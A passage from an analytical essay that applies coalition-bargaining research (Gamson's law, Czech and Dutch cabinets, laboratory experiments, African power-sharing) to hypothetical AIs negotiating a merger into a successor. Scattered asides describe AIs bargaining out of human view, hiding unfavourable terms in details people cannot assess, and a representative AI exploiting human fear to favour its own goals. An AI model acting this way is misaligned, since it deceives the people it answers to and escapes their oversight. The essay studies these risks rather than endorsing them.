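Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping every government that the largest party had formed, and the formateur's bonus was still 14 points. This is their best evidence, although a second-largest party can also be much bigger than its partner. Michael Laver, Scott de Marchi and Hande Mutlu challenged both the theory and the data analysis in 2011 and found no formateur advantage, as Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason recount.

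So bargaining power affects the division of ministries, but less than seats do. It may also partly explain why small parties get a bonus. For a party of C's size, the log-ratio model from the previous section also predicts about 26 percent, using seats alone. Very small parties tend to have more voting weight than their seats suggest, so if a regression leaves out voting weight, its estimate of the bonus for being small will include some of the reward for being needed. A weak AI that nobody needed might therefore not get the average small-party bonus.

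Leverage may also be harder to use when there are many possible deals. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason cite a 2004 study by Royce Carroll, Gary Cox and a colleague in which being pivotal mattered less as the number of minimal winning coalitions grew, meaning coalitions that would lose their majority if any member left. Presumably a party has more trouble convincing others that they need it when those others have a dozen ways to reach a majority. A weak AI would therefore want few potential partners in the talks.

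### The Czech government of December 2025

In the Czech cabinet formed after the October 2025 election, the largest party needs both of its partners for a majority. ANO, the party of the businessman Andrej Babiš, won 80 of the 200 seats in the lower house. Freedom and Direct Democracy (SPD), on the far right, won 15, and the Eurosceptic Motorists won 13 (Czech Statistical Office, *After four years voters changed the composition of the Chamber of Deputies*, 2025). A majority is 101 seats. ANO would have 95 with SPD alone and 93 with the Motorists alone, but the three together have 108.

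Radio Prague International's *Babiš announces 16-member cabinet plan with SPD and Motorists* describes an agreement that gave ANO nine posts, including prime minister, SPD three and the Motorists four. The table compares these numbers with three possible rules.

| Party | Seats | Posts received | Strict proportion | Log-ratio model | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANO | 80 | 9 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 5.3 |
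| SPD | 15 | 3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Motorists | 13 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

The small parties brought 26 percent of the coalition's seats and got 44 percent of the posts. Most of that gain is the bonus that small parties ordinarily get. ANO got one post fewer than the log-ratio model predicts, and the Motorists got one more.

Voting weights don't explain the result any better. Across the whole parliament, the minimum integer weights are 4 for ANO, 2 each for the next two largest groups, and 1 each for the Pirates, SPD and the Motorists, with six of the 11 needed to win. Dividing the cabinet by these weights would have given ANO 10.7 posts and its partners 2.7 each. But using these weights assumes that any parties can govern together. By seat count alone, ANO could have reached 102 seats with just the Mayors and Independents, who had 22. Ogrodnik (2026), in *Appointment of Andrej Babiš's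 Third Government in Czechia*, reports that ANO's conflict with the outgoing governing parties, including the Mayors, was so intense that it negotiated only with SPD and the Motorists.

If ANO really had no other possible partners, then each of the three parties could have prevented a majority, and bargaining power alone would have given each a claim to a third of the cabinet, but the actual division was not close to that. One reason may be that the small parties had little choice either. OSW's *Babiš's new government* (2025), an analysis from a research institute in Warsaw, notes that SPD had no alternative to an alliance with ANO. A party that can bring down a government but has no other way into office can't easily use that threat. According to IES (2025), a research institute in Lublin, the Motorists' leader did at least rule out supporting a one-party ANO cabinet from outside, which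 would have given ANO the party's votes without giving the party any ministries.

The count of posts also overstates what SPD got. OSW reports that it gave up the right to nominate politicians to the cabinet, and that its three ministries went to outside experts whom Babiš reportedly chose. Counting those three as his would give him 12 of the 16 posts, or 75 percent, almost exactly ANO's share of the coalition's seats. In return SPD received, among other things, the post of speaker and a say in key decisions. It also dropped its demand for referendums on leaving the European Union and NATO without much resistance. The Motorists kept the environment ministry but couldn't install the man they wanted there, because the president objected to him. By November 2026 the Government of the Czech Republic listed someone else in the post.

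A weak AI could end up with something like the SPD's ministries. The successor's combined goal might give human welfare a respectable weight, but the strong AI might choose how welfare is defined. The weak AI would need leverage over the definition as well as the weight.

### Promises made before an election

The Czech parties began their talks after the election. Carroll and Cox found in *The Logic of Gamson's Law* (2007) that parties divide ministries more closely in proportion to seats when they agree before an election to govern together. They argue that a promise to share ministries this way makes each partner campaign harder.

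In one model, two parties can sign a pact before the campaign and choose how much the division of ministries will depend on seats and how much on bargaining power. An extra seat usually leaves a party's bargaining power unchanged, so a pact based on power gives it little reason to work for more seats. Under a pact based on seats, each extra seat brings the party more ministries. The extra seat also benefits the partner by making a joint majority more likely.

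Carroll and Cox give an example of two equal allies facing one large party. If the allies divide ministries by bargaining power, they have a 50 percent chance of winning a majority together. If they divide them entirely by seats, each puts more than twice as much effort into the campaign and their chance rises to 72 percent. They do best when about nine-tenths of the division depends on seats, because beyond that point the burden of additional effort offsets the gain. Similarly, the members of Portugal's Democratic Alliance announced before the elections of 1979 and 1980 that they would govern together, won, and divided the ministries in proportion to seats.

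To test the model, Carroll and Cox compared 47 majority coalitions from 27 democracies between 1997 and 2005. Where the partners had a clear pact before the election, the coefficients were 0.96 for seat share and 0.03 for voting weight, almost perfect proportionality to seats. In the other governments they were 0.49 and 0.38. The contrast also appeared in Western European data from 1945 to 2000, where governments without a clear pact had coefficients of 0.64 and 0.25, close to what Warwick and Druckman found.

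Pacts can't be the main cause of Gamson's law unless many of them are secret. Only 6 percent of the governing parties in the Western European data had joined a clear pact, yet ministries there followed seats fairly closely. Carroll and Cox think some of the other governments probably rested on pacts that the parties never clearly announced, but this is difficult to check. The difference between governments with and without pacts holds within France, Germany and Italy, so national institutions probably don't explain it. But parties that sign pacts may already get along unusually well, and comparing governments within a country doesn't remove such differences in trust.

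AIs could face a similar incentive if they agreed to merge while still competing with a common rival. A promise to weight goals by contribution would give each of them a reason to contribute more. A weak AI would lose the small-party bonus under such a promise, since parties with a pact divide ministries almost exactly in proportion to their seats. In exchange, it might be protected if the others turned out not to need it. In Carroll and Cox's model, a partner in a pact based on seats gets its ministries even if the others win a majority without it.

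The stronger partners keep this promise because they would lose future deals by breaking it, but after a complete merger there are none to lose. The promise would help a weak AI only if something else enforced it, for instance if the AIs built the successor together and fixed its goal before they knew which of them would be needed. The strong AIs would have no reason to offer a pact if there were no common rival or if a weak AI's effort made no difference to the outcome.

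### Bargaining in front of voters

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2020), Martin and Vanberg argued that party leaders also care how a deal will look to their supporters, most of whom notice only its simplest features. Voters can easily see whether a party with half the coalition's seats got half the ministries, but few can judge whether it got the right ones. A party with a strong bargaining position may therefore accept a proportional number of ministries, which lets its partner save face, and get the rest of what its position entitles it to in ways that voters don't notice.

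Martin and Vanberg's main example is the second government of the Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, in office from 2012 to 2017. Rutte's liberal VVD and the Labour Party (PvdA) were almost the same size, and each got seven of the 14 posts. But the VVD had more alternative partners. They estimate that it had 64 percent of the bargaining power, enough to claim nine posts. The two parties disagreed most about the economy, and the VVD took five economic ministries to Labour's three. Of the 3,432 ways to give each party seven posts, the actual one was among the best 20 percent for the VVD and the worst 15 percent for Labour.

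Martin and Vanberg looked for the same pattern in their data on 308 governments. They measured a party's bargaining power by how likely it was, compared with its partners, to get into another government if the current talks failed. They then calculated each party's policy risk, which is high when partners with very different views control the ministries that matter most to it. To separate this risk from the number of ministries the partners held, they divided it by that number.

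Parties with fewer ministries than their bargaining power would justify faced less policy risk. If two parties each hold about half the ministries in their governments, but one has much more bargaining power than its share of ministries and the other has much less, the weaker party's predicted risk is more than 50 percent higher. The relationship was statistically significant and in the expected direction in about nine out of ten governments, and the results were similar when Martin and Vanberg used the Banzhaf index to measure bargaining power.

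This would explain how ministries can follow seats when bargaining power is also at work. It also means that studies that only count ministries underestimate the value of bargaining power. But the number of ministries enters into both quantities that Martin and Vanberg compare, so some of the association could come from arithmetic. They also didn't test whether voters punish leaders who win too few ministries. Voters don't seem to expect a party's policy influence to match its size in any case. Bowler, Gschwend and Indridason, in *Coalition Policy Perceptions*, found that voters expect small parties to "punch above their weight".

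Merging AIs would have no voters to impress. If parties keep their visible shares proportional because they have an audience, AIs negotiating in private would have no reason to do the same, and the weights on their goals would depend on bargaining power. Compared with proportional weights, this would help a weak AI whose consent was essential and hurt every other weak AI.

However, people might still be watching if the AIs negotiated while humans had some control over them. The visible weight on human welfare would then be like a party's number of ministries. The AIs could agree on a generous figure and offset it in details that few people could assess, such as how the successor measures welfare or how much it discounts the distant future. A weak AI that understood these details might accept the trade because the people it answered to liked the figure.

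### The parties that got nothing

Everything so far concerns parties that got into government. In the 45/45/10 parliament, A and B can govern together and leave C with no ministries, so C's average share of ministries depends on how often it gets into government as well as on its share when it does. If the three possible two-party governments are equally likely, C is in office two-thirds of the time. With half the ministries each time, it would average a third, which is what the power indices give it. The indices describe this kind of expected share, before anyone knows which government will form. If C gets 26 percent of the ministries when it is in office, its average falls to 17 percent.

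The number of ministries a partner would take also affects whom a formateur chooses. If ministries mostly follow seats, A keeps about 74 percent of them by governing with C but only half by governing with B, so C should get into office more often. A weak AI might likewise improve its chances of joining a merger by asking for little. The incentive to choose partners who take less may not be strong, since Gamson's original theory relied on it and predicted coalitions badly.

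In the Czech parliament, the Pirates won 18 seats, more than either SPD or the Motorists, and had the same formal voting weight, but they got no ministries because they opposed ANO. SPD had five more seats in the previous parliament and was shut out of government. It then lost a quarter of its seats and received three ministries. Seats can't explain that change, which happened because ANO now needed SPD and was willing to work with it.

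A party that gets a very poor offer can also stay out of government. Gamson's law is fitted only to parties with ministries, so it omits such refusals, which is another reason small parties seem to do well under it. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason question whether fairness explains proportional cabinets, since a norm of fairness ought to give the opposition something too. Any such norm seems to apply only among parties that have already agreed to govern together.

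Exclusion would probably be worse for an AI than for a party. The Pirates kept their seats and can try again at the next election, but an AI left out of a merger might lose everything it had to the merged agent. Cabinet data give no reason to think the strong AIs would include it out of fairness if they could merge safely without it, and a proportional rule among the members would not help an AI that was left out. A slight pro-human preference inside one of the strong AIs is less likely to be excluded, because it is represented whenever that AI takes part in the talks.

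## Laboratory bargaining with unequal votes

In real parliaments, parties with more seats usually have more bargaining power too, so it is hard to tell which of the two determines their share of ministries. An experimenter can separate them by changing players' votes without changing their bargaining power. For example, any two of three players form a majority whether the three have 33 votes each or 45, 45 and 9. If the players divide money differently in the second case, the votes themselves must be the reason. The 9-vote player is in almost the same position as party C in the 45/45/10 parliament of the previous section.

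Economists have mostly run such experiments to test two models of bargaining. Both predict that this change in votes won't affect how partners split the money, but they predict different splits.

### Offers and demands

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, one of the three players, chosen at random, proposes a division of, say, $30. Everyone votes on the proposal without amending it. If a majority accepts it, the game ends. Otherwise the game starts over with another random draw for proposer.

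Suppose the players care only about their own money and don't hold grudges from earlier rounds. Before chance picks a proposer, each can expect $10, because each is equally useful for making a majority. A failed proposal returns everyone to that point, so a player who votes no can again expect $10. The proposer therefore offers $10 to one player and nothing to the other, and keeps $20. This split is the same whether the partner has 45 votes or 9.

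In the model, the 9-vote player still averages $10 when each player's probability of proposing matches its share of the votes, even though it then proposes in only one round out of 11. If its expected winnings fell below $10, it would accept a smaller offer, and both large players would want it as their partner. In the symmetric solution, they choose it 90 percent of the time, which exactly makes up for its proposing less often.

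In Massimo Morelli's demand bargaining, published in 1999, each player states how much it wants for itself rather than proposing how to divide the whole sum. The first player makes a demand and names who goes next. If the first two demands fit within the total, the second player can close the deal. If they don't, the third player makes a demand and can join whichever of the others leaves it enough. When no deal is possible, everyone starts again.

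If the first player demands $18 of the $30, the second could take the remaining $12, but it does better by demanding $17. The third then prefers to join the second for $13 rather than the first for $12, and the first player gets nothing. If the first player demands $15 instead, the second gains nothing by undercutting, because it would have to demand less than the $15 it can get by joining the first. The two partners therefore get half each, regardless of how many votes they have.

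Gamson's hypothesis instead predicts that a 45-vote player with a 9-vote partner should get 83 percent of the money and its partner 17 percent, because the larger player contributes 45 of their 54 votes. Gamson also expected players to favor the winning coalition with the fewest total votes, so both large players would always choose the small one as a partner.

### Nine votes against forty-five

*Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) reports a test of these predictions at Ohio State University. Groups of three divided $30 under the Baron-Ferejohn rules. Each session had ten rounds, with new groups each round, and participants received their earnings from one randomly chosen round plus $8 for taking part. Some returned for another session as experienced players. The treatment with 33 votes each had 27 inexperienced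 and 12 experienced participants. The treatment with 45, 45 and 9 votes, in which players with more votes were more likely to propose, had 24 inexperienced and 15 experienced participants.

With equal votes, proposers in two-player deals kept 55 percent of the money. Proposers with 45 votes kept 58 percent when inexperienced and 57 percent when experienced, far below the 83 percent that a proportional split with a 9-vote partner would give them. The partners' shares are even clearer evidence against proportionality. *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) reports that experienced 45-vote proposers gave a 9-vote partner 42 percent on average, almost the same as the 43 percent they gave a partner with five times as many votes.

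Proposers kept less than the two-thirds they could keep under the model. Players rejected at least 97 percent of offers below a third and about half of the offers of exactly a third. Given these rejection rates, a proposer would earn the most on average by offering between 45 and 50 percent, which is close to what proposers offered.

Self-interest explains this better than a concern for fairness. When Fréchette and colleagues analyzed the votes, they found that people voted almost entirely on their own share, with little regard for how much the proposer kept or whether someone else got nothing. Most proposals, including 84 percent of those by experienced players with unequal votes, paid only two of the three players, so each player's insistence on a decent share for itself did not help the one left out.

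The 9-vote player was left out of coalitions less often than the others. Experienced 45-vote players offered it money in 77 percent of their proposals and offered the other 45-vote player money in 47 percent. These figures total more than 100 because some proposals paid everyone. Gamson's theory also predicts a preference for the small player, but a much stronger one. In another treatment with the same votes, where all three players were equally likely to propose, the gap shrank to 61 percent against 45 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The preference for the small player therefore seems to have depended on how rarely it got to propose, as the Baron-Ferejohn model implies. With so few participants, however, the difference between the treatments is uncertain.

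### Paying players by the vote

A single player with 45 votes has no obvious claim to more money than one with 9, but a party leader can at least argue that a larger party has more members to satisfy. Fréchette and colleagues tested this argument in their second experiment. Groups of three divided $50 by demand bargaining. In each group, two players had two votes each and the third had one. In one treatment, all players kept everything they won. In the other, the two-vote players kept only half, as if they had to share with another member. Each treatment had 33 inexperienced and 15 experienced participants.

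Gamson's law predicts that a one-vote player with a two-vote partner will get a third of the money, while Morelli's model predicts half. When players kept their full winnings, the one-vote player got 51 percent in two-player deals between inexperienced players and 49 percent between experienced ones. When the experimenters paid by the vote, the one-vote player's share was 42 percent with inexperienced players and 46 percent with experienced ones. In the last five rounds of the experienced session, no deal was closer to Gamson's prediction than to Morelli's. The larger players' argument had some effect at first but later stopped working, probably because the one-vote players learned how much the others needed them.

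Across the treatments, 89 percent of inexperienced players' final deals and 97 percent of experienced players' gave nothing to one player, whose votes weren't needed. The one-vote player was in about two-thirds of the experienced players' two-player deals, as we would expect by chance, because two of the three possible pairs include it. If we count its share as zero in the deals that excluded it, the one-vote player averaged a little over 30 percent of the money with 20 percent of the votes.

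A small party can get a share far larger than its size if another party needs it, but it gets nothing if the others reach a deal first. A weak AI that can take part in only one merger might reasonably accept a lower average share for a better chance of being included.

Asking for less can help a player get into a deal. In the equal-vote version of the demand game, some deals between inexperienced players needed a third demand because the first two were incompatible. The players left out of these deals had asked for 58 percent on average, compared with 49 percent for those included.

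### Why the data can still look like Gamson's law

Fréchette and colleagues ran a regression of money on votes for their first experiment, similar to the ones political scientists run on cabinets. They found a clear relationship, which we might not expect if votes mattered so little. Among inexperienced players, an extra percentage point of the coalition's votes came with 0.37 points more of the money.

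They then simulated 198 rounds in which players followed the Baron-Ferejohn model exactly. These players ignore votes when they divide the money, but the slope was still 0.40 because players with more votes are more likely to be chosen as proposers, and proposers keep more. In the 45/45/9 game, the model predicts that a large player will propose to the small one nine times as often as the small one proposes to it. Most deals between them therefore give two-thirds of the money to the player with 83 percent of their combined votes. A regression can't separate the effect of that player's votes from the effect of making the proposal.

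Coalitions that vary in size can produce the same illusion. Suppose all players have one vote and always share equally. In a two-player deal, each has half of the coalition's votes and gets half of the money. In a three-player deal, each has a third of the votes and gets a third of the money. These points lie exactly on the line Gamson's law predicts, even though all players have equal votes. In the demand experiment, the usual regression gave a slope of 0.58. When Fréchette and colleagues instead required Gamson's theory to predict who would join as well as what they would get, the slope fell to 0.16.

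Political scientists no longer use the law to predict who joins a coalition, so that second test is a little unfair. But the experiments do directly contradict the proportional split, since partners with very different numbers of votes got nearly the same amount of money.

These two effects don't easily explain away the cabinet data either. The slope for Western European cabinets is about 0.8, much steeper than in either experiment. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that this is because real parliaments have more parties, and seats approximate bargaining power better when there are more than three. But when Warwick and Druckman compared seats directly with voting weight, seats still mattered more. Something about forming a real government that these laboratory games left out seems to make seats matter.

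### Choosing partners before dividing the money

The missing element may be the order of decisions. In both Ohio games, players chose a partner and a division at the same time, whereas party leaders often announce whom they will govern with before working out who gets which ministry.

Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, tested whether this matters with 432 students at the University of Valencia. They also corrected a weakness of the pay-per-vote treatment, in which a two-vote player took home only part of the money they were given and the experimenters kept the rest, so giving money to large parties reduced the players' total earnings. In Valencia, every vote belonged to a person. Groups of five formed parties with one, two and two members, and groups of seven formed parties with one, one, two and three. One member of each party negotiated over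 100 points while the others watched, and the party shared its winnings equally.

For the first minute, the negotiators could suggest divisions but couldn't accept any. In the baseline treatment, they could then accept one, as in the earlier experiments. In the second treatment, they could also form a binding coalition after the first minute, before agreeing on how to divide the points. In the third, they could form one from the start. Once a majority had formed a binding coalition, only its members went on negotiating.

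Early commitment made the results look like Gamson's law. When negotiators could commit from the start, the median division was 2.3 percentage points away from proportionality, compared with 9.0 in the baseline. Kamm and Siegenthaler also estimated how much proposers' shares depended on the proportional prediction and on a prediction based on bargaining power. The coefficients were 0.38 for proportionality and 0.54 for bargaining power in the baseline, and 0.69 and 0.19 with early commitment. The latter pair is close to what Warwick and Druckman found for seats and voting weight in cabinets. The two studies measured bargaining power differently, so the close match may be partly luck, but early commitment is the best laboratory explanation so far of why parties receive cabinet posts in proportion to their seats.

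A party has leverage when it can threaten to leave for another partner, and it loses that leverage once it commits. Committed partners must then agree on a division, and equal pay for each person is an attractive one. When negotiators could commit and accept divisions at the same time, commitment made no noticeable difference, because a rival could break up a coalition that was still forming by offering someone a better deal.

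Small parties gave up their leverage by committing early, and many didn't do so at first. Only a third of the groups that could commit early formed a binding coalition in the first round, but by the seventh all of them did. Small parties that committed in the first minute received on average 7.6 percentage points more than they could have expected from open bargaining, counting the chance of being left out. They could have won an even larger share by holding out, but only if they got into the deal.

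A weak AI could face the same choice if the AIs agreed on who would merge before they agreed on the weights. A binding early commitment would protect it from exclusion but might not get it a proportional weight. The Valencia parties split their points in proportion to votes because this paid every person equally. A unit of computing power isn't a person with a claim to equal pay, so AIs would have less reason to agree on proportional weights. The parties also differed only in size, whereas AIs that had committed to each other could still have very different prospects if the talks broke down.

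### Unequal disagreement points

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, studied bargaining in which some players get more than others if talks fail. They changed the Baron-Ferejohn game so that each rejected proposal carries some chance of ending the bargaining for good. If that happens, each player gets a fixed payment, called its disagreement point.

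In the paper's worked example, three players divide a dollar, and each rejected proposal has a one-third chance of ending the bargaining. If bargaining ends this way, player 3 gets 50 cents and the others get nothing. If everyone must agree, a deal gives the players 50 cents more in total than they would get without one, and on average they share this gain equally. Players 1 and 2 therefore each expect about 17 cents, and player 3 expects about 67.

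Now suppose that two votes are enough. If a proposal fails, player 3 can expect 33 cents and each of the others 25, so player 3's vote costs more. Players 1 and 2 therefore offer each other 25 cents and leave player 3 out. Player 3 gets money only when it proposes, and it averages 25 cents, compared with about 38 for each of the others. Its good disagreement point, which helped it when everyone had to agree, now hurts it.

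Miller and colleagues tried this with 240 students at the University of the Basque Country, who divided 100 tokens with the same one-third chance of breakdown. The table shows the players' average earnings, including games that ended without a deal.

| Disagreement points | Votes needed | Average earnings, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 60 | Two of three | 33.1, 33.1 and 28.5 |
| 0, 0 and 60 | All three | 12.3, 12.3 and 58.7 |
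| 0, 20 and 40 | Two of three | 32.5, 32.4 and 30.4 |
| 0, 20 and 40 | All three | 12.5, 27.0 and 44.2 |

The players' earnings followed their disagreement points closely when everyone had to agree. Most of the differences in earnings disappeared when two votes were enough, and the strongest player earned significantly less than the others only when its disagreement point was 60. In those games, a proposer with a disagreement point of zero formed a two-player deal with the other zero-point player 59 percent of the time and with the strongest player only 6 percent of the time. Most of the remaining proposals gave something to everyone.

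These results complicate the idea that a weak AI is safest when every AI must consent. A veto forces the others to offer the weak AI something, but no more than they would lose if the talks failed. Suppose that two strong AIs could each secure 45 percent of the available resources without a merger and the weak one could secure nothing. The merger would then add only 10 percent of the resources, and under the model's rule the weak AI would get a third of that, or 3.3 percent of the total. This might still be plenty for keeping humans alive, but it is far less than an equal share.

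Requiring everyone's consent also made proposals more likely to fail. With disagreement points of 0, 0 and 60, 38 percent of first proposals passed when all three parties had to agree, compared with 79 percent when two were enough. A weak AI with a veto would lose the most if bargaining failed.

The majority games look more encouraging for a weak AI, but they depend on a rule that may have no counterpart among AIs. When two students made a deal without the strong player, that player lost the tokens it would have received if the talks had failed. Two weak AIs could do the same to a strong one only if together they could defeat it. If the strong AI could keep what it had, leaving it out wouldn't free any of its resources for the others to divide.

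### Experience and fairness

The Ohio players gradually stopped giving more to those with more votes, and larger groups seem to learn to do the same. In *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) had groups of five play the Baron-Ferejohn game, changing the votes while holding bargaining power constant. They report that the votes affected the results at first, but that the effects became small or disappeared with experience. In an earlier conference version, Maaser, Traub and Paetzel (2017) had emphasized the "strong evidence" that this power illusion exists.

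The evidence is mixed. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton in which partners' shares were either proportional to votes or more equal than that. Players had at most five attempts to agree and got nothing if all five failed.

Even without earlier mergers to learn from, a capable AI could work out the bargaining problem in advance or simulate it many times. It would probably recognize sooner than a student does that a measure of power is misleading, so it might not give votes weight as the beginners did. Any benefit that a strong AI got from merely looking large might therefore be brief, as might any benefit that a weak AI got from a rule of thumb the others hadn't examined.

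In all of these experiments, players bargained through numbers on a screen. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, instead let groups of three chat freely for five minutes. Any deal had to include one "big" player, and people who had done better on an earlier task were more likely to get that role. The treatments varied how much money the big player could make with only one of the other two. The big player's share rose with this amount, but the big player did very well only when one of the others was left out. Equal splits were common, and players often appealed to fairness, especially when bargaining power was very unequal.

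Another treatment included a player who added nothing to the value of any deal. The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, gives such a player zero. In the chat experiment, these players received on average a fifth of the full group's money. This is an important exception to the rule that an unneeded party gets nothing, but it seems to come from people's sense of fairness, and perhaps from how hard it is to tell someone in a conversation that they will get nothing. Language models learn from human writing and might pick up some of this reluctance. A weak AI that nobody needed would depend on the bargaining AIs having kept it.

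## Presidential and African cabinets: when parliament cannot dismiss the leader

Governments that parliament can't dismiss resemble a merger more closely than Western European cabinets do, because a small party can't bring them down by leaving. Autocracies are the extreme case, because their leaders often don't have to win honest elections either.

### Ethnic groups in African cabinets

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, studied 15 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from independence to 2004. Most were autocracies for most of that time. Without reliable elections to measure each party's strength, they looked at ethnic groups, the main basis of political organization in the region. They identified the ethnicity of more than 90 percent of about 4,000 ministers, then compared each group's share of the cabinet with its share of the population.

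According to a common view of African politics, a "Big Man" at the top keeps power and money for his own group. Even specialists have overstated this. One wrote in 1993 that Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, was excluding the country's two largest groups, the Kikuyu and the Luo, when both had ministers in his government. Across the 15 countries, the fitted line was

cabinet share = 0.77 × population share + 0.11 if the leader belongs to the group + adjustments for country and year

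The slope is close to the 0.79 that links seats to ministries in Western Europe, but the fit is looser. The African line explains 55 percent of the variation in cabinet shares, while Browne and Franklin's correlation implies 86 percent for European parties. The African data also include groups with no ministers, which studies of Gamson's law leave out.

The leader's group had an advantage of 11 percentage points. In an average cabinet of 25, that is the leader's own post and nearly two more. Leaders also gave other groups important ministries. For the top posts, such as defense, finance and foreign affairs, the slope was 0.76. The leader's group saw its advantage rise to 21 points, but there were only about nine such posts, so this meant the leader's own and roughly one more.

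In an earlier version of the paper, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012) found that ethnic groups with at least a tenth of the population had a minister 94.5 percent of the time. Among all ethnic groups, many of them tiny, the figure was only 55 percent. The groups with ministers still made up about 79 percent of the population in these autocracies on average, not counting Liberia. By comparison, only about half of the voters in a typical parliamentary democracy have their party in the cabinet.

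### Rebels outside, plotters inside

Francois and colleagues explain these numbers with a model in which the leader can lose power to a revolt by groups outside the government or a coup by people inside it. Each group has an elite, and each elite member brings the same number of ordinary supporters to whichever side he joins. The leader uses ministries to secure the loyalty of enough elites to stay in power.

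The threat of revolt determines how many people the government must include. If one excluded group revolts, all the others join it, and their chance of winning equals their share of the population. Victory brings a new leader, who might give them posts. But the fighting permanently reduces the value of every post, whoever wins. The outsiders could also wait, since the leader might die or fall for some other reason. Francois and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 11.5 percent a year. With that figure and their assumption about how much people discount the future, a leader is safe from revolt if his government includes at least this share of the population:

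share included = 1 − 2.19 × D ÷ (1 − D)

Here D is the fraction of the posts' value that a revolt would destroy. If a revolt would destroy 10 percent, the leader has to include about 76 percent of the population. If it would destroy 5 percent, he has to include 88 percent, because outsiders have less to lose by fighting. If it would destroy about a third, he doesn't have to include anyone outside his own group.

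The threat of a coup determines how much each insider gets. From time to time an insider has a chance to seize power. He stays loyal if his current payment is at least as large as what he could expect from trying:

payment = chance that the coup succeeds × (his share of the posts as leader + the personal rewards of leading)

After giving his allies their posts, a leader has to share the rest with the whole elite of his own group. An insider from a large group would have to share them with more people if he took over, so a coup is worth less to him and the leader can keep him loyal with less. If posts were all that mattered, the smaller amount each insider needs would exactly offset the larger number of insiders, and every group in the government would get the same total regardless of size. But a leader also gets personal rewards, such as prestige and private wealth, that he doesn't have to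 share. Every insider could win these by taking over, so the leader must compensate each of them for not doing so, and a group with twice as many insiders needs twice as much of this compensation.

Each group that the leader fully includes therefore gets a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its size. The line that fits European cabinets has the same form, with an intercept and a slope below 1. The intercept looks like a bonus for small parties in Europe, but in the African model it gives the leader a reason to leave small groups out, because a small group gets the same fixed amount as a large one and so receives more per supporter. The leader includes the largest groups first and stops when he is safe from revolt. The smallest groups never get posts unless one of their own becomes leader.

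In this model, nobody votes or has to trust a promise. The division lasts because neither side would gain by breaking it. The leader could dismiss his allies at any time, but he would need to replace them with others who would demand at least as large a share. The allies could plot against him, but they expect to do no better that way.

### Do the threats explain the shares?

This is hard to confirm directly, because a threat that works is never carried out. By one count, the 15 countries had only five rebellions between 1960 and 2004, but coups were common enough to allow a rough check. Francois and colleagues used the division of posts to estimate how often a coup would succeed. Their estimates averaged 35 percent across the ten countries where they were reliable, and the actual success rate in the countries they studied was 32 percent.

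They also compared their threat model with five simpler ones. The "Big Man" model, in which the leader's group takes everything, fitted far worse. In the best of the five, a despot hands out posts in proportion to population for show but keeps a large bonus for his own group. The threat model still fitted better, mainly because it accounts for large groups getting somewhat less than proportional shares. This doesn't prove that threats are the cause, since other explanations could also predict that large groups get less. In the democratic years in the data, a simple proportional rule fitted better than the threat model. This is what we would expect if elected leaders worry less about coups and revolts, but there were too few such years to be confident.

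Countries also differed widely from the average. The model estimates that an extra percentage point of the population added 0.82 points to a group's share of the cabinet in Kenya, 0.20 in Côte d'Ivoire and nothing in the Republic of the Congo. A group that knew only its size could not have predicted its cabinet share well.

The end of the Cold War also tests the model. Superpowers had armed both governments and rebels, which made civil wars more destructive. In the model, such wars allow a leader to govern with fewer groups, because rebels have more to lose. Francois and colleagues found that the estimated loss from a revolt fell in every country after 1989. They infer this loss largely from how many groups each government included, so the finding mostly means that cabinets became more inclusive once foreign military support declined. That fits the model, but sub-Saharan countries also held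 almost twice as many elections in the 1990s as in the 1980s, which could have had the same effect.

If the model is right, a leader who becomes safer keeps more cabinet posts. Francois and colleagues fitted it to the years up to 1980 and used it to predict the following decades. The predicted share for the leader's group averaged 24 percent of the posts. When they made coups in the model a quarter less likely to succeed, that share rose to 34 percent, with the same groups still in government. Making revolts more destructive had a larger effect. In the 2012 version, reducing what a revolt would leave intact by a tenth lowered the share of the population represented in the cabinet from 76 to 48 percent and gave the leader's group 56 percent of the posts.

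### Posts for an elite

Francois and colleagues warn that the elites who get a group's ministries often pass on very little to its ordinary members, and extend the model to show why. A minister needs his group's support to keep his post, and the group would rather have him run the ministry than an outsider. The two sides bargain over how to split the post's value. If members don't care which group runs a ministry, the minister keeps half. The more they fear being mistreated by a minister from another group, the more he can keep. So each group's elite gains from ethnic tension and has a reason to stir it up.

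A weak AI that negotiated on behalf of humans could exploit them in the same way. The more people feared the other AIs, the less they could ask of their own representative, and it might accept a deal that gave weight to some goal of its own. This problem wouldn't arise if the AI valued human welfare for its own sake. But the people relying on it would have to know that it did before the talks, since they couldn't replace it after a merger.

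### Presidents with fixed terms

In a presidential democracy, voters elect the president separately from parliament for a fixed term, and parliament can't end that term with a vote of no confidence. The president often still needs other parties' votes to pass laws and may offer them ministries in return. If those parties leave the government, the president stays in office. Semi-presidential systems, such as France's, have both an elected president with real powers and a prime minister whom parliament can dismiss.

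Chaisty and Power's *Gamson going global?* compares the three systems using coalition governments in 97 countries between 1966 and 2019. It counts each year of a coalition as one case, for a total of 1,551. The leading party had a larger share of the ministries than of the coalition's seats in 36 percent of cases in parliamentary systems, 44 percent in semi-presidential systems and 82 percent in presidential ones. Presidents' parties were also more likely to keep the most prestigious ministries, such as defense and finance.

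Presidents with greater powers share ministries less proportionally, according to work by Thiago Silva on presidential systems and Cristina Bucur on semi-presidential ones, both cited by Chaisty and Power. A president who can make laws with little help from parliament has less reason to trade ministries for votes there. Being well organized also seems to gain a party little under a president. In parliamentary systems, cabinets were more proportional where parties had strong organizations and loyal voters, presumably because such parties are valuable allies and hard to cheat. Chaisty and Power found no such effect in presidential systems.

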